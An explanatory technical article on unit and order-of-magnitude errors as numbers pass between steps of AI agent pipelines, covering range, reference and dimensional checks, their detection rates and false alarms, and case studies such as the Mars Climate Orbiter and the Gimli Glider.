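# Magnitude and unit sanity checks in multi-step agent pipelines

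## Quantities, units and how they pass through an agent pipeline

A sanity check on a number is a quick test of whether its unit is the one the calculation needs and whether its size is believable. Engineers, pharmacists and accountants have long made such checks by eye. The checks are newer for AI agents, which look up figures, convert them, calculate with them and pass the results to further steps, often with nobody reading the numbers in between. A program that accepts numbers will usually accept a figure that is a thousand times too large, because it is still a well-formed number.

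### Numbers and their units

ISO's *Quantities and units*, a chapter of the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude is expressed by a number and a reference together. The reference is usually a unit, an agreed amount of the same kind of thing, such as the metre or the kilogram. More loosely, "quantity" means a number with its unit, such as 5 kg. This sense is more useful for tracking values through software.

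A rod 5.34 m long is also 534 cm long. The number is a hundred times larger because the unit is a hundred times smaller. ISO writes the relation as {Q} = Q / [Q], where Q is the quantity, [Q] the unit and {Q} the bare number. A conversion factor is the ratio of two units, such as km/m = 1,000. A unit slip occurs when a person or program takes a number in one unit to be in another, which makes the result wrong by the ratio of the two units. For example, revenue in thousands of dollars, read as dollars, comes out 1,000 times too small. Temperature is an exception because the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales start from different zeros, so no fixed factor converts one to the other (22.5 °C is 72.5 °F).

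A dimension is the kind of quantity being measured, regardless of the unit. Metres and feet both measure length, while kilometres per hour and knots both measure speed, which is length divided by time. The International System of Units bases its dimensions on seven quantities, including length, mass and time. Money is not one of the seven, but treating it as another dimension is convenient, with dollars, cents and thousands of dollars as its units.

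A magnitude error is a value wrong by a large factor, often a power of ten, whatever the cause. A unit slip can cause a magnitude error, but either can occur without the other. For example, reading feet as metres is a unit slip that makes a length wrong by a factor of only about 3.3, while typing an extra zero causes a magnitude error with no unit slip.

### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and acting on what they return. Some developers use the word more narrowly. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves it for systems in which the model chooses its own steps, and uses "workflow" for those in which ordinary code fixes the order. The distinction makes little difference to what happens to a number as it passes through the system.

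A tool is a program outside the model, such as a database search, a calculator or a payment service. The model calls a tool by writing out its name and inputs, then other software runs it and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, gives an example in which a model calls a weather tool for New York and gets back a line of text with the temperature as 72°F.

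A pipeline is a sequence of steps, by one agent or several, in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. In the simplest form, which Anthropic calls prompt chaining, each model call processes the output of the previous call. A handoff is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word only for transferring a conversation to a specialist agent, but here it also covers a search result entering a model's context or a model filling in a field of a payment request. Units tend to get lost at handoffs because often only the number is passed on.

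### Why "a number" is not enough

Tools come with a definition, or schema, that lists the fields going in and out and the type of each. The documentation of the protocol's Ruby library, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, contains a weather tool whose definition, in shorthand, comes to this:

```
in:   location: string
      units: celsius | fahrenheit
out:  temperature: number
      condition: string
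      humidity: integer
```

The caller may choose either scale, but the result gives the temperature as "a number" without a unit in both cases. The agent that made the call can still check its own request to see which scale it chose, but a later step that receives only the result has no way to determine the unit.

The type comes from JSON Schema, a language for describing data, in which "number" covers any integer or decimal. Tool developers can add the unit in a free-text description, as the specification does in another example, where the temperature field's description mentions Celsius. The description helps a model or programmer who reads it, but it does not convert or reject a value of 72 that arrives in Fahrenheit. *JSON Structure* (Vasters, 2026), an internet draft for a related schema language, proposes separate "unit" and "currency" labels alongside the type. These labels are also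 annotations. They do not change the basic validation of the data, and validators without the extension must ignore them.

A loud error stops a step or returns a failure message, while a silent fault is a well-formed but wrong result with no message. In Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, the guide to the protocol's Python library, a weather tool is declared to return three fields, and its data supplier stops sending one of them, humidity. The call fails and the client receives an error flag. If the supplier had instead changed the unit of humidity, the field would still have held a number, and the call would have succeeded unless the tool's author had also set limits on the value.

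### How a wrong magnitude gets in

A retrieval program often splits a long document into passages, or chunks, and gives the model only those that best match the question. In a financial table, the words "in thousands" appear once, above the columns, so a split between the header and the figures leaves the figures without a unit. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured how often this happens in the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, where some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees). The median distance from a row of figures up to the header with its unit was 13 lines, and the longest was 143. Of the chunks that contained figures, 67.4% had no unit when chunks were 800 characters long, compared with 5.4% when they were 4,000 characters long.

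Tamang and colleagues largely fixed this with a simple chunking program that searched back up to 200 lines for the header and copied it into the chunk. With 2,000-character chunks, this cut the share without a unit from 18.0% to 0.3%. These percentages come from a single document and count missing units, not wrong answers. A model may still guess a missing unit correctly, but it has to choose between two readings that differ by a factor of 100 and both look like plausible sums of public money.

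A model can copy the digits and drop the unit even when the header is in its context. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes an example from a system that answers questions about company filings. The retrieved passage gave total revenues "in millions", but the model answered with the bare dollar figure. The paper puts the error at a factor of 1,000, but dropping "in millions" makes the answer wrong by a factor of a million.

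Payment services present the opposite problem, a unit smaller than people expect. Their APIs (the interfaces through which other programs send them requests) commonly take amounts in the currency's smallest unit. Stripe, a large payment company, explains in its *Supported currencies* documentation that a program must send 1000 to charge 10 US dollars but 10 to charge 10 Japanese yen, since the yen has no smaller unit. The Icelandic króna is an exception because it no longer has a subunit, but a charge of 5 krónur still needs the value 500 for compatibility with older software. The Ugandan shilling works the same way, although the page also lists it among the currencies that need no multiplication.

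In *Working with Monetary Amounts*, a guide from the payment company Square, an amount of 400 with the currency code USD means $4.00. An agent that reads it as $400 has mistaken the unit despite the label, because "USD" identifies the currency but doesn't specify whether the amount is in dollars or cents. When an agent sends an amount in dollars instead of cents, the charge is too small. Stripe enforces a minimum charge of $0.50 on accounts that settle in dollars, so an agent that means to charge $40 and sends 40 gets an error. If it means to charge $75 and sends 75, the amount is above the minimum and the customer pays 75 cents.

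Number punctuation can also cause magnitude errors. English uses a point before decimals and a comma between thousands, and German does the reverse. Kaye (2026) points out in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* that 123.456 copied unchanged between the two is therefore wrong by a factor of 1,000. The size of the error depends on how many digits follow the mark. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a model trained to reason in Greek, reports that its scoring program stripped the comma from 3,5 and read 35, which is ten times too large. Among 1,100 mathematics answers, the program also marked five correct ones wrong because they used Greek thousands separators, as in 17.500. These were too few to alter the study's results, but no test written in English would have exposed the fault. The English convention is also much more common in the text models learn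 from. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, counted number formats in large bodies of training text and found that the form 922,436.38 made up 63% of occurrences, against under 7% for 922.436,38.

Sometimes a number loses its decimal point before the text reaches a model. Tamang and colleagues' PDF-to-text program put the digits of an interest rate in one table cell and its decimal point in the cell below, so 11.00 per cent became 1100. Outright magnitude errors of this kind affected only 11 rows, 0.09% of those with numbers. They are not unit errors, and better search would not fix them because the correct figure is no longer in the text.

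The symbols for two metric units can differ by a single character. A milligram (mg) is a thousandth of a gram and a microgram (µg) is a millionth, so a dose of 50 µg recorded as 50 mg is a thousand times too large. If the record has a field for the dose but none for the unit, it loses the character that distinguishes the two.

A percentage can be stored as a number from 0 to 100 or as a fraction from 0 to 1, and the two differ by a factor of 100. The Model Context Protocol's documentation uses both forms for relative humidity. An example in its specification has the value 65, and one in its Python guide has 0.83. Both choices are sensible, but a pipeline that averages these values from two tools, one built on each example, will get about 33, which is a plausible humidity for a dry afternoon.

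Steps can also skip a conversion or repeat one. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models answer questions from supplied passages, asked for a data capacity in gigabytes, and some models replied "500 MB", as in the source, instead of 0.5 GB. The two quantities are equal, so a human reader would not be misled, but the answer causes an error if the next program drops the unit and puts 500 into a field meant for gigabytes. A conversion can be repeated when two steps are each correct on their own. For example, an agent might convert a $20 price to 2,000 cents, as the payment service requires, and the code that sends the request, written for prices in dollars, might multiply by 100 again. The service would then receive 200,000 and charge $2,000.

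### An invented example: one lost header

In this invented example, a company's annual report has a table headed "in thousands of dollars", with revenue of 48,200 this year and 44,600 last year. Elsewhere the report lists 240 employees. An agent has to find the company's growth and revenue per employee, then rank it by size against a competitor whose revenue, from a different source, is $9,500,000. The retrieval step returns the revenue row without the header, so the agent takes both figures to be in dollars.

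| Result | With the header | Without the header |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $48,200,000 | $48,200 |
| Growth on last year | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Revenue per employee | $200,833 | about $201 |
| Larger company | this one | the competitor |

The growth rate is still correct because both revenue figures are missing the same factor of 1,000, which cancels in the ratio. Growth is (48,200 − 44,600) / 44,600, or 8.1%, whether the unit is dollars or thousands of dollars. Revenue per employee is too small by a factor of 1,000 because the revenue figure is missing that factor and the employee count is correct. A comparison with wages is enough to show that $201 a year per employee cannot be right.

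The error in the ranking is harder to catch. Two companies are in the wrong order, but the ranking contains no strange number, and every tool call in the sequence succeeded. A later step that receives the order without the revenues has no evidence of the error. A reviewer who checks the work by recalculating the growth rate will find that rate correct, and may then trust the rest more.

Two kinds of check could stop a magnitude or unit error from passing through the pipeline. A self-check relies on a language model's judgement, whether the agent reviews its own work or a second model does. An external validator is code outside the model that tests a value against a rule, a unit, a range or an independent source. Anthropic describes both kinds, the first as a model that evaluates another's answers in a loop and the second as programmed "gates" between the steps of a chain.

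In the question-answering system described in *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG*, the reviewing model caught a dropped "in millions" and sent the question back, and the second attempt was right. The system's validator compared numbers without converting their units, so it rejected the correct value "$394.3 billion" where the source had "$394,300 million". Such false alarms led to needless second attempts, which could introduce new errors. Accuracy went from 31% to 32% when the researchers switched the validator off, but that difference is far too small to be reliable with 150 questions.

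When a value fails a check, a validator can pass it to the agent with a warning or withhold it. A range check tests whether a value lies within the limits expected for that kind of quantity. In the invented case, it would catch the $201 if somebody had set a minimum of, say, $10,000 for revenue per employee. Comparison with a reference value, an independent figure for the same quantity, would catch the error in the revenue itself. Last year's total is a natural reference, but the agent would have to fetch it from another document because the 44,600 in the next column was under the same lost header.

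## What unit checks and range checks can detect in principle

A program can test a number in four main ways. It can check that the number falls within a set range (a range check), compare it with a reference value, check that the units in the calculation fit together (a dimensional check), or compare a total with the sum of its parts (reconciliation). Each method misses some errors however well it is programmed, because the data it compares don't contain the information that would expose them.

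### Dimensional consistency

Adding, subtracting or comparing two quantities makes sense only if they have the same dimension. To test this, a program can store each dimension as a list of exponents. McKeever (2022) writes speed, for example, as (1, 0, −1), meaning length to the power 1, mass to the power 0 and time to the power −1. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Two quantities can be added only if their lists are identical.

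*Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026), a design paper for a compiler, applies this rule to force minus mass times acceleration. Both terms have the exponents (1, 1, −2) for length, mass and time, so the subtraction passes. If a programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, the second term becomes (1, 1, −1) and the compiler rejects the line before the program runs. Such mismatches are easy to overlook. *Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception* (Huang, He et al., 2023) includes a test that deliberately mixed poundals, a unit of force, with dynes per centimetre, which measure force per unit of length. The October 2023 version of ChatGPT missed the mismatch, though the units' exponents for length differ.

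A purely dimensional check accepts 3 metres plus 3 feet because both are lengths, even though adding the bare numbers gives a meaningless 6. A unit check also compares the units and either converts one or reports the mismatch, as working checkers for program code do. Temperature needs an extra rule because a difference of 1 °C equals a difference of 1 kelvin, but the two scales' zero points are 273.15 degrees apart, according to the US edition of the official text on SI units (NIST, 2019). A converter therefore has to distinguish a temperature of 10 °C from a temperature change of 10 °C.

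No unit check can detect a label that was wrong from the start. In the invented annual report, the agent took 48,200 thousand dollars to be 48,200 dollars. Every later step can treat that figure as dollars, convert it to cents and add it to other dollar amounts without any contradiction. Haynes restates a theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy that a compiler can deduce the units of other variables from the few a programmer declares, or establish that no consistent set of units exists. This saves a lot of labelling but guarantees only consistency, so one wrong declaration at an input can give the wrong unit to everything calculated from it. Wrong declarations are common. McKeever cites an experiment in which people chose the correct unit for a variable only 51% of the time.

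Different quantities can also share a dimension, as energy and torque (the turning effect of a force) do. By convention, torque is given in newton metres, not joules, but a program that reduces both units to metres, kilograms and seconds cannot distinguish the two quantities. McKeever gives the example of a spinning turbine, whose kinetic energy is half its moment of inertia times its angular velocity squared. If a programmer divides by the elapsed time squared instead of multiplying by the angular velocity squared, the result is wrong but still has the correct unit. McKeever proposes attaching a name such as "torque" to each value and forbidding the addition of values with different names. However, multiplication removes the names, so programmers must put each multiplication inside a function that declares what its result is.

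Dimensionless numbers are even harder to check. Mohr and Phillips (2014), in *Dimensionless Units in the SI*, describe a turntable rotating at 1 radian per second, which is also 0.16 cycles per second or 57 degrees per second. The SI rules of the time let a writer replace both "radian" and "cycle" with the number one, so the same rotation could be written as "1 per second" or "0.16 per second", which differ by a factor of 2π. Flater (2024), in *Unit one is intrusive*, describes the same problem with bits and bytes, which differ by a factor of eight, and points out that a calculator following the rules literally would add an angle to an amount of data. An August 2024 update to BIPM's *SI Brochure* (2019), the official definition of the system, improved the descriptions of angles and dimensionless quantities, but a checker that stores only dimension exponents still cannot tell these quantities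 apart. It also accepts a humidity of 83 in place of 0.83, a formula missing its factor of ½, and a number with an extra zero.

### Limits, totals and reference values

A range check needs an idea of what is normal but doesn't need units. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives animal weight as an example of a quantity with upper and lower bounds, and warns that a zero may stand for a missing value. *Data editing* (Hoogland, van der Loo and colleagues, 2011), a Statistics Netherlands handbook, distinguishes hard rules, which only an error can break, from soft rules, which a correct value sometimes breaks. A negative body weight breaks a hard rule, while 160 kg breaks at most a soft one. The limits that catch magnitude errors are mostly soft, so narrowing them to catch more errors also flags more correct values, such as those of people who really do weigh 160 kg.

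Reconciliation uses exact arithmetic instead, so the result does not depend on which values are normal. Hoogland and colleagues give a record with turnover of 353, costs of 283 and profit of 115. Turnover minus costs should equal profit but comes to 70, so at least one figure is wrong, though the rule does not show which. Changing turnover to 398, costs to 238 or profit to 70 would each restore the balance. The handbook prefers changing costs to 238, since swapping two digits of 283 is a likely slip. The same method works on counts returned by related API queries.

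If every figure has the same unit error, the parts still add up to the total. In one example from the handbook, a Dutch firm reported turnover of 3,148,249 and 936,142 in two categories, and 4,084,391 in total. The sum is correct, but the firm answered in euros when the form asked for thousands of euros. Comparing parts with totals works better when only some of the figures are wrong, which the handbook says can happen when several people each fill in part of a long form.

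A reference value exposed the Dutch firm's error. In its short-term business statistics, Statistics Netherlands compares a firm's turnover with its most recent earlier figure, and treats the new figure as a thousandfold error if it is more than 300 times the earlier one. This firm's earlier total was 4,040 and the ratio was 1,011, so the program divided the new total and its parts by 1,000. A correct figure would trigger the rule only if turnover had grown more than 300-fold, and a thousandfold error would escape only if turnover had fallen by 70% or more. The rule normally misses a hundredfold error, and it also misses figures that are 1,000 times too small because it has no lower limit.

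The reference must not contain the same error as the value. If a firm wrongly answers in euros two years running, the ratio between the years is normal, so Hoogland and colleagues want reference data that someone has already checked. *Progressive Cleaning and Mining of Uncertain Smart Water Meter Data* (2020) used each meter's own readings as the reference. A change of unit partway through a series causes a sudden jump, and the study's score for such jumps was at most 60 in clean series and at least 200 in series with a unit error. This check would miss a meter that has reported in the wrong unit since its first reading, because the error causes no jump.

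### How an error grows or shrinks in later steps

An agent often checks the final result but not the inputs. Whether this check catches an input error depends on how the calculation changes that error.

Many formulas have the form y = c · x₁^a · x₂^b. If x₁ is wrong by a factor k, y is wrong by a factor k^a. Body mass index, for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so height has the exponent −2. A person of 70 kg and 1.75 m has an index of 22.9. Entering the height as 175 makes k equal to 100, so the result is 10,000 times too small, at 0.0023. Even a loose range check catches that. But a weight of 154 pounds entered as kilograms gives an index of 50, which is unusual but possible. Exponents between 0 and 1 shrink an error. The time an object takes to fall is proportional to the square root of the height, so reading millimetres as metres makes the height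 1,000 times too large but the time only about 32 times too long.

Sums behave differently. Suppose an item x contributes a share s = x/T to a total T. Replacing x with kx changes the total to T + (k − 1)x, which is the old total multiplied by

1 + (k − 1)s.

If an item that should be 1% of the total is 1,000 times too large, the total is multiplied by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99. If the item is 1,000 times too small, the total falls by only about 1%. Making an item too small can never lower the total by more than that item's share, but there is no limit to how far making it too large can raise the total. A check on the total will therefore find many of the upward errors and almost none of the downward ones, unless the item is a large part of the total. The same formula applies to an average, because the number of items does not change.

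An upward slip also changes the parts' shares of the total. In the example, the wrong item grows from 1% of the total to 91%, so a check on the largest share may catch it even when the correct total is unknown. Subtraction removes the protection against downward slips. With the corrected Dutch figures, turnover of 353 minus costs of 238 gives a profit of 115. If the costs are 1,000 times too small, the profit comes out at about 353, three times the correct figure. The formula still applies, but the costs now enter it as a negative share of the profit, −238/115, or about −207%.

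If two numbers are wrong by the same factor k, their ratio is still correct because k cancels, as it did in the invented report's growth rate. Ratios are therefore a poor test for unit slips that affect a whole document or form, and a survey of Italian water supplies suggests that such slips can be the most common kind. Di Zio, Guarnera and Luzi, in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005), analysed returns from 2,041 municipalities that had to report the water they supplied and the water they invoiced, both in thousands of cubic metres. Their method classified 241 records as containing a unit slip, and both figures were wrong in 215 of these (89%). Comparing the two figures would have missed all 215.

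Di Zio and colleagues found the unit errors by dividing each volume by the municipality's population, which did not have the error. They say that ratio checks can catch unit errors when one of the two variables is free of error. So for an agent, revenue per employee is a more useful check than profit as a share of revenue, provided that the number of employees does not come from the same table.

### The power of a range check

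How likely a range check is to catch a given error depends on how much correct values vary. The calculation is easiest on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying by k becomes adding log₁₀ k. The unit on this scale is the decade, a factor of ten. Assume that the logarithms of the correct values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and set the limits at μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ. An error by the factor k moves every value by d = log₁₀ k decades without changing the spread. For an error upwards, the moved value exceeds the upper limit if the original value was above μ + 3σ − d. The probability of this is

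Φ(d/σ − 3),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. There is also a small chance, Φ(−d/σ − 3), that the value lies below the lower limit despite the error. An error downwards gives the same result with the limits swapped.

Adult body weight has a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 decades. Three standard deviations are 0.3 decades, a factor of two, so with a typical weight of 75 kg the limits are about 38 and 150 kg. Reading pounds as kilograms makes the number 2.2 times too large, so d is 0.343 decades and the detection probability is Φ(0.43), or 67%. The check catches the error for anyone heavier than 68 kg, whose weight in pounds is above 150, and misses it for anyone lighter.

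Revenue varies much more from one firm to another. Suppose, for illustration, that the spread is one decade. If typical revenue is $1 million, the limits are $1,000 and $1 billion. A thousandfold error equals the distance from the middle to either limit, so the check catches it half the time. The invented company's misread revenue of $48,200 falls well inside the limits.

| Error factor | Detected, spread of 0.1 decades | Detected, spread of 1 decade |
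|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

To catch 95% of errors of a given size, a range check needs that size, d, to be about 4.6 times the spread, σ, with both measured in decades (powers of ten). That is a factor of 2.9 when σ is 0.1 decades, and a factor of 44,000 when σ is one decade, which is larger than most unit errors.

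Checking the ratio of this year's revenue to last year's restores the power, because the ratio is near one for large and small firms alike and so has a smaller spread than revenue itself. If that spread is 0.1 decades, meaning a change of about 25% in a year is ordinary, the limits are half and twice last year's figure. The table's first column then applies, and the check catches a tenfold slip almost every time instead of one time in fifty.

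The reference value has to correlate closely with the value being checked. If the logarithms of both years' figures have spread σ and correlation ρ, the logarithm of their ratio has spread σ√(2(1 − ρ)). When σ is 1 decade, reducing the spread of the ratio to 0.1 decade takes a correlation of 0.995, and with a correlation below 0.5 the ratio varies more than the revenue itself. The same firm's revenue from last year may well correlate closely enough, but a competitor's revenue probably does not.

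Real data depart from the normal distribution. In the Italian survey, Di Zio and colleagues tested the two largest groups of records and rejected normality in both. Among the correct records, the main problem was heavy tails, which means there were more extreme values than in a normal distribution. Heavy tails cause a range check to raise more false alarms than the formula predicts. Data that mix distinct groups, such as small shops and multinationals, need separate limits for each group.

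Errors in the data used to set the limits are a worse problem, because they widen the limits. Suppose a share p of the values is too large by the same factor, d decades, and the correct values do not vary at all. The mean of the mixed data is then pd above the correct values, and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)). The wrong values lie (1 − p)d above the mean, which is less than three standard deviations whenever p exceeds 10%. Any variation among the correct values widens the limits further. In the Italian survey, about 11% of the figures for each variable contained a unit slip, so the typical thousandfold error would have fallen within limits of three standard deviations calculated from the raw data.

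Di Zio and colleagues avoided this by building the error into their model. A thousandfold slip moves a record by a known distance on the logarithmic scale, so their program looked for four groups of the same shape at fixed distances, one each for records with no slip, a slip in the first figure, a slip in the second, and a slip in both. It then calculated the probability that each record belonged to each group. They compared its results with the official correction procedure. Excluding the 73 records that the method had set aside for manual review, 1,911 were either correct or had only a unit slip, and the program classified all of them correctly. It put twelve records with other kinds of error in the group with slips in both figures. The researchers attribute this to factors of 100 and 10,000 that the model did not include.

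### False alarms

Limits at three standard deviations flag 0.27% of correct values. When most values are correct, these false alarms can outnumber the errors detected. Suppose that one value in 1,000 is wrong and that the check catches 95% of the wrong ones. Among 100,000 values, it flags 95 of the 100 wrong values and about 270 of the 99,900 correct ones, so only about one flag in four marks an error.

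Moving the limits changes the balance a great deal. The next table varies the limits while holding the error rate and error size constant.

| Limits, in standard deviations | Wrong values flagged, of 100 | Correct values flagged, of 99,900 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 100 | about 4,550 | 2% |
| 3 | 95 | about 270 | 26% |
| 4 | 74 | about 6 | 92% |

Limits at four standard deviations look good here, but the last column assumes the normal distribution holds far out in the tails, where it is least reliable. The column also depends on how common errors are. If one value in 100 were wrong, 78% of flags would be real errors even with limits at three standard deviations.

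False alarms accumulate over a pipeline. If an agent handles 50 correct numbers and a validator tests each one independently at three standard deviations, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9973⁵⁰, or 13%. A validator that only warns would then issue a needless warning in about one run in eight, and one that withholds values would withhold a correct number equally often. Automatic correction can also create magnitude errors, for example by dividing a correct but unusual figure by 1,000. Adding more checks of the same kind does not solve this. Tuyisenge (2025), in *Multivariate Ratio Edits*, notes that testing several ratios separately increases false alarms and still misses errors that offset one another.

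Flags are more useful when ranked by how much they could change the result. Di Zio and colleagues multiplied the size of each possible error by its probability and divided by the estimated total. Most records scored close to zero. By their calculation, reviewing the two highest-scoring records was enough to bring the expected error from remaining unit slips below 0.1% of the totals. They reviewed another 71 records because the values fitted none of the four groups. An agent that needs only a total can rank its flags using the formula for sums, and will seldom need to stop for a downward slip in an item worth 1% of the total.

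### Deliberate changes

These probabilities apply to accidental errors, whose size is unrelated to the limits. Somebody who alters a number deliberately can choose one that falls within them. With the revenue limits above, a firm with typical revenue could report 900 times the true figure and pass. A comparison with last year's figure limits the change to a factor of two if the firm's true revenue has not changed. Reconciliation adds little if the same person can alter a second item or the total to match, and a dimensional check adds nothing because the altered number keeps its unit.

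A range check can also miss drift if each accepted figure becomes the reference for the next. Someone can then multiply the reported revenue by 1.9 every year without crossing the limit, and after four years it is 13 times its original value. Comparing each figure with the one from a fixed starting year would expose the drift, as would comparing it with a source that the person cannot edit, such as a tax register.

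## Case reports of unit and order-of-magnitude errors

The probabilities above assume that somebody runs the check and acts on the result. The five cases below, drawn from accident inquiries, correction notices and press reports, show what happens when people don't. People or conventional software produced the wrong numbers, not AI agents. But the numbers passed through handoffs much like those in an agent pipeline, where one person or program accepts another's figure without checking it.

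### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999 as it was going into orbit. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigation software used to estimate the spacecraft's path.

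NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) reports that a program wrote impulse data to a file in pound-force seconds, although the file's specification required newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the program recorded an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds as 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second. The error passed through three handoffs: from the program to the file, from the file to the navigation software, and from the estimated path to the people planning course corrections.

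Each error was small, but there were many of them because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They fired this often because sunlight pressing on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array kept adding momentum to the flywheels. By the time the orbiter reached Mars, it was about 170 km lower than planned.

The navigators had signs of trouble for months. Formatting faults made the files unusable until April 1999, so at first the team estimated the effect of the firings from timings the contractor e-mailed. Within a week of switching to the files, they could see that the files understated the effect of the firings, but they had no good way to measure the error. Their tracking used the Doppler shift of the radio signal, which shows motion only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. They discussed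 the discrepancy by e-mail instead of filing a formal problem report, and nobody resolved it.

The last course correction, on 15 September, aimed to bring the spacecraft within 226 km of the surface at its closest approach. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared one. Using corrected impulses, the navigators later calculated that the true figure was 57 km, below the 80 km that engineers considered the lowest survivable altitude. A range check with an 80 km limit would have passed every one of the earlier estimates, so their steady fall was a better warning than any single value.

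The spacecraft's computer also sent Earth a reference value, the velocity change from each firing calculated in metric units, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing these values with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error. Comparing them with the ground program's values should have worked better, since the ratio would have been about 4.45 at every firing. A range check on the impulse alone would have been less reliable. By the formula in the previous section, it catches 95% of slips of this size only if the spread of correct values is no more than 0.14 decades, a factor of about 1.4.

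The simplest check would have been to work out one firing by hand before launch and follow it through to the navigation software. The board found no sign that anyone had run such an end-to-end test. After the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers on 27 September, and the unit error was found two days later. Edward Stone, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, regretted in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

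### Air Canada Flight 143

On 23 July 1983, a Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa ran out of fuel. The pilots glided it to a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely. Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, called it simplistic to blame the accident on a metric mix-up. The aircraft's fuel gauges were blank, and the airline's rules did not allow it to take off in that condition. Without gauges, the crew and ground staff had to calculate the fuel by hand, which none of them had learned to do.

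This aircraft was one of Air Canada's first four to measure fuel in kilograms, while most of the fleet still used pounds. The ground staff measured the depth of fuel in the tanks and converted it to litres with a table. To convert litres to kilograms, the first officer asked the fueller for the "specific gravity" and was given 1.77, which is the weight of a litre of jet fuel in pounds. The correct figure for kilograms is about 0.8. The term "specific gravity" didn't show which unit the figure was in, because specific gravity is properly a comparison with water and has no unit. Apparently nobody had told the fuellers that the new aircraft needed a different figure.

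Lockwood reconstructed the calculation that probably followed, and set out the correct one.

| Step | As calculated in Montreal | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597, taken as kg | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Still needed to reach 22,300 kg | 8,703, taken as kg | 16,120 kg |
| Litres to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,917 | 16,120 ÷ 1.77 × 2.2 = 20,036 |

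The conversion factor was wrong by a factor of 2.2, but the amount to add came out four times too small because the factor was used twice. It first overstated the fuel already in the tanks, which cut the calculated amount still needed by a factor of 1.85. It then made the conversion back to litres too small by a further factor of 2.2. The fueller rounded the order up to 5,000 litres, so the aircraft left with 12,682 litres, or about 10,200 kg, which was less than half of what the flight needed.

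Ouellet, one of the technicians, thought the result had to be roughly halved to give kilograms. He did not know the exact figure, ran out of paper and left the calculation to the others. The pilots' operations manual had a formula that included the division by 2.2, and it listed the specific gravity of jet fuel as 0.80, but nobody checked the manual.

Captain Pearson checked the figures on his circular slide rule and correctly found no arithmetic error, but he used the same wrong conversion factor, so the check could only confirm the result. In Ottawa, technicians measured the tanks again and found 11,430 litres. The fueller there supplied a factor of 1.78, and the captain calculated a figure above 20,000, which matched what he expected after allowing for the fuel burned on the first leg. This second check used a new volume measurement but the same faulty factor as the first.

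Another crew had got the calculation right that same morning, before the aircraft left Edmonton for Montreal. Captain Weir and his first officer checked the fuel in about a minute and a half. Weir knew from experience that the factor for kilograms was around 0.8.

That one reference value was enough to expose the error, and a program could have used it too. The density of jet fuel changes only slightly with temperature, so even generous limits on kilograms per litre would exclude 1.77. A check on the final fuel figure would have missed the error, because the crew had calculated the order to bring that figure close to the number on the flight plan.

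After the accident, Air Canada replaced the term "specific gravity" on its fuel form with "conversion factor", which doesn't state a unit either. The FAA (2024), the US aviation regulator, has republished Lockwood's recommendations. Lockwood recommended one standard unit throughout the airline, because a mixed fleet is inherently dangerous, and treated the choice between metric and Imperial units as secondary.

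### A missing zero in a journal article

Recalculation would have been the right check for a 2024 study in *Chemosphere* that tested black plastic household items for flame retardants, which can end up in them through recycled electronics. The study estimated that contaminated kitchen utensils would expose a person to 34,700 nanograms a day of one such chemical, BDE-209. It compared this with the US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 60 kg adult, that is 60 × 7,000 = 420,000 nanograms a day, but the article gave 42,000.

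*Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) corrects the paper's figure for the reference dose. The estimated intake was 83% of the wrong figure but is 8% of the right one. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder therefore replaced the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose with one that it is an order of magnitude lower. They added that the error did not affect the paper's overall conclusion.

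A dimensional check would not have caught this magnitude error because the units were correct. Kilograms cancel in the multiplication, leaving nanograms per day whether or not the number is right. A reader who didn't already know the dose for an adult had no reason to find 42,000 odd. Doing the multiplication with a calculator or a single line of code would have given the right answer.

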